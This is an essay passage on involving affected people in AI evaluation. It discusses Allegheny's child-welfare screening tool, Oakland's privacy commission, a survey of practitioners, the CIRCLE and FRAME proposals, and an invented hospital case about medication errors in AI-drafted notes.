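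One of Pandey and Saxena's cases is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used since August 2016 to score the risk to children when someone calls the child-welfare hotline. They quote the county's published answers to common questions, where it says community engagement was a priority throughout. The county lists six meetings about the project, three of them held early to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders". It also had an outside ethics review and evaluations of the tool's introduction and effects.

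Pandey and Saxena looked up who those stakeholders were. The evaluation of the tool's introduction lists agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. No document they examined records that any family whose data the tool uses took part. The documents discuss data ownership and accuracy, but not affected families' objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to a child.

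This is good evidence about the county's records but weaker evidence about what happened in the meetings, because Pandey and Saxena analysed 22 documents from three places and interviewed nobody. An advocacy group may have raised the objection without anyone writing it down. Pandey and Saxena included documents written by community groups in Detroit and Oakland but none from Allegheny, where they rely on a separate 2019 study of affected families. Rhema Vaithianathan co-wrote that study and was first author of the report on how the tool was developed, so at least one person close to the project knew by 2019 what families thought. According to Pandey and Saxena, the county's 2024 evaluation still covered only accuracy and racial disparities.

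Evaluating those things was worthwhile. Pandey and Saxena cite an independent analysis which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in how often their cases were selected for investigation, and that staff used their own judgement to reduce it to 9%. But measuring that gap can't settle whether the county should score families at all.

Oakland, in California, came closer to giving residents real influence. Any new surveillance technology there needs the city council's approval, and the council must first consider the recommendation of a privacy commission independent of the police. Pandey and Saxena attribute the difference to four conditions: a power to refuse that existed before any consultation began, an independent body, a burden of proof on the agency, and an annual review. But a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office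 of withholding documents the commission had requested. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff.

A related problem is that companies often don't ask affected people at all. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared official guidance with what practitioners do by reading 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, surveying 130 people who work on AI systems, and interviewing ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations hoped that participation would give affected people more power over decisions. Only 11% of the practitioners gave that as a reason for involving anyone, while 58% wanted to understand people's needs and 48% wanted to make the product easier to use.

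| Group | Practitioners who said their system affects this group | Practitioners who involved this group |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

So even if all the practitioners who involved affected non-users worked on systems that affect non-users, about two thirds of the practitioners with such systems left these people out. For the general public, the figure is about six in seven.

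Timing also limited people's influence. The most common methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which usually happen after the company has decided what to build. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with its users or the people it would affect. Eight said that what they learned from people could conflict with their company's commercial interests.

The respondents weren't a random sample of the industry, since 99 of them came from Prolific. The interviewees volunteered to talk about participation and probably cared about it more than most, so ordinary practice may be worse than they described.

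### Letting people in the setting define the measures

Three related proposals aim to involve people before anyone has chosen what to measure. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how to turn a vague worry into something an evaluator can observe. The evaluator collects people's concerns through interviews, workshops and documents, groups them under defined concepts, and then describes how the system could cause each problem and what evidence would show it. The evaluator records all of this in a "context brief", along with which questions a test on a computer can answer and which require watching people at work.

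One example is an invented rail company that wants software to rank job applicants. A concern is that staff may rely on the software too much. The brief suggests that a recruiter with many applications and little time may trust whoever is at the top of the list. The company would need to know how often recruiters overrule the ranking, whether anyone records this, and whether recruiters read the software's summary before the application itself. A benchmark of the ranking software would not show any of this.

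The example also shows how easily affected people can be left out. Job applicants are on the initial stakeholder list, but the company interviews only recruitment staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. The sample brief then names recruiters, a hiring manager and an operations representative, but no applicants. An applicant might have asked whether she could find out why the software ranked her low, which the others had less reason to ask.

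Context specification is the first of six stages in a larger framework, which Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, present using an imaginary classroom chatbot:

1. *Contextualize.* Teachers, school leaders and the community say what matters to them, for example that teachers might let the chatbot make decisions for them.
2. *Identify.* Evaluators choose methods and situations in which they could observe this.
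3. *Represent.* They run trials with teachers from different schools and with different experience of AI, alongside automated tests of the same situations.
4. *Compare.* They analyse the results, such as how often teachers check the chatbot's quizzes against what pupils are supposed to learn.
5. *Learn.* They discuss the findings with the people who raised the concern.
6. *Extend.* They keep monitoring, and start again if the chatbot or the way people use it changes.

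Under the framework, evaluators can recruit extra people who don't use AI and give their answers more weight, so that the results don't describe only enthusiasts. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues acknowledge that the framework takes more time, money and expertise than an automated benchmark, and that many teams couldn't keep it going alone.

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) is meant to share that cost. Virginia State University's *FRAME* page describes it as an initiative to give evidence to people outside AI development who have to make decisions about AI. Under the plan Schwartz and Waters (2026) describe in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, large panels of people would carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report what happened, including when they corrected an answer, worked around a problem or gave up. A program would run the same tasks without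 people. Comparing the results could show, for example, that a system gives correct answers in automated tests but that people have to spend ten minutes checking each one.

Schwartz and Waters call the panel members "observers and reporters rather than raters". They are somewhere between raters and users. They see what it is like to work with the system, but someone else sets the task, and the result doesn't affect them. A nurse on such a panel could report that a draft note was hard to correct, but not that a patient later received the wrong tablets.

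Organisations would pay FRAME to run trials on questions they choose, while the university's policies would govern the methods, analysis and publication. This may protect the answers from a sponsor's influence, but not the choice of questions. For example, a government office could pay to find out whether its benefits chatbot saves staff time, but possibly nobody would pay to find out whether claimants want to speak to a person.

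None of the three proposals includes results from a real deployment. The rail company and the classroom are illustrations, and FRAME was still building its facilities when Schwartz and Waters described it. Reva Schwartz co-wrote all three proposals, so they aren't independent endorsements of the approach. The case for them is based on the known weaknesses of benchmarks and small studies, and it is still unclear whether organisations that use them make better decisions.

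### One cycle for the wrong tablet

A hospital could combine the methods on a smaller scale without adopting any of these frameworks. The following figures are invented.

**Reports reveal the error.** In one month, the hospital receives 14 reports about medicines in its notes: nine from patients, three from doctors and two from pharmacists. Staff check them against the recordings and confirm 11. In eight of these, the note listed as current a medicine the patient said she had stopped taking. The hospital tells the company straight away.

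**The people who reported the problem help define it.** Patients want medicines they have stopped taking removed from the current list, and their reasons for stopping written down. A pharmacist adds that dose changes get lost in the same way. A doctor doesn't want the software to delete anything without telling her, because patients sometimes confuse two tablets. The hospital decides to count signed notes that list a medicine as current even though the patient said she had stopped taking it, and to study doses separately.

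**A random sample shows how common the problem is.** Reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen visits, and patients mention stopping a medicine in 100 of them. The software's draft is wrong in 20 of those 100, and doctors correct 8 before signing, which leaves 12 wrong notes. That is 1.2% of all visits (95% interval about 0.7% to 2.1%) and 12% of the visits in which the problem could occur.

**The error becomes a test.** The hospital and the company assemble 200 recordings, with the patients' permission. In half of them the patient has stopped a medicine, and in the other half she is still taking it but complains about it or talks about stopping. Without the second half, software that deleted every medicine a patient complained about would get a perfect score. The hospital withholds some recordings from the company so the company can't tune the software to all of them. The company then proposes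 three fixes.

| Version | Stopped medicines listed as current, out of 100 | Medicines still in use but removed or marked as stopped, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Current software | 20 | 0 |
| Fix A: delete the medicine | 3 | 9 |
| Fix B: mark it as stopped in the medicines list | 5 | 1 |
| Fix C: list all changes at the top of the note | 5 | 1 |

Fix A is the best at removing stopped medicines, but the hospital rejects it because it also removes nine that patients still need.

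**Raters compare the remaining fixes.** B and C make equally few mistakes and differ only in how they present the information, so the test can't show which is better. Twenty doctors each compare the two versions of 15 notes alongside the transcripts and say which they would find easier to check. They choose C in 186 of 300 comparisons (62%). The hospital also asks whether each note is acceptable, in case the doctors dislike both. Several patients read the notes too, and object to the phrase "non-compliant with medication" for someone who stopped because a tablet made her dizzy. The company changes the wording in both versions.

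**An outcome measure checks whether the fix works in practice.** The raters had time to read, but doctors in a busy clinic may ignore a list at the top of a note. The hospital therefore randomly assigns half its doctors to fix C and leaves the rest on the current software. Reviewers who don't know which doctors have the fix compare signed notes with recordings until each group has 300 visits where the patient had stopped a medicine. About one visit in ten qualifies, so they have to check about 6,000 recordings.

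They find 36 wrong notes in the group with the current software (12%) and 12 in the group with fix C (4%). The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 12, or somewhat wider if a few doctors account for many of the errors. The hospital also counts repeat prescriptions for stopped medicines, a measure closer to actual harm, and finds 9 in the first group and 4 in the second. These counts are too small to show whether the fix made a difference.

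The software's log shows that doctors with fix C take 10 seconds longer to sign each note. A doctor with 300 visits a month therefore spends an extra 50 minutes and avoids about 2.4 wrong notes, or roughly 21 minutes per wrong note avoided. The hospital has to decide whether that is worth it, because the trial can't determine this. Doctors lose the time and patients are the ones whose notes are wrong, so both have reason to be part of that decision.

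**The hospital goes back to the reports.** It tells the people who reported the error what has changed. The number of reports about medicines may rise because patients have learned that someone reads them, so the hospital can't use that number to judge the fix. It reads the new reports for problems the fix may have caused. For example, a patient might write that her note now says she has stopped a tablet when she only said she would like to. The hospital would then add her recording to the test.

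Another patient may write that she doesn't want software to record her visits at all. No version of the note would satisfy her, so her request can't become a test case or a comparison between two fixes. Pandey and Saxena recommend that agencies publicly document such demands. The hospital could do the same and send the demands to someone with the authority to stop using the software or let patients refuse the recording.
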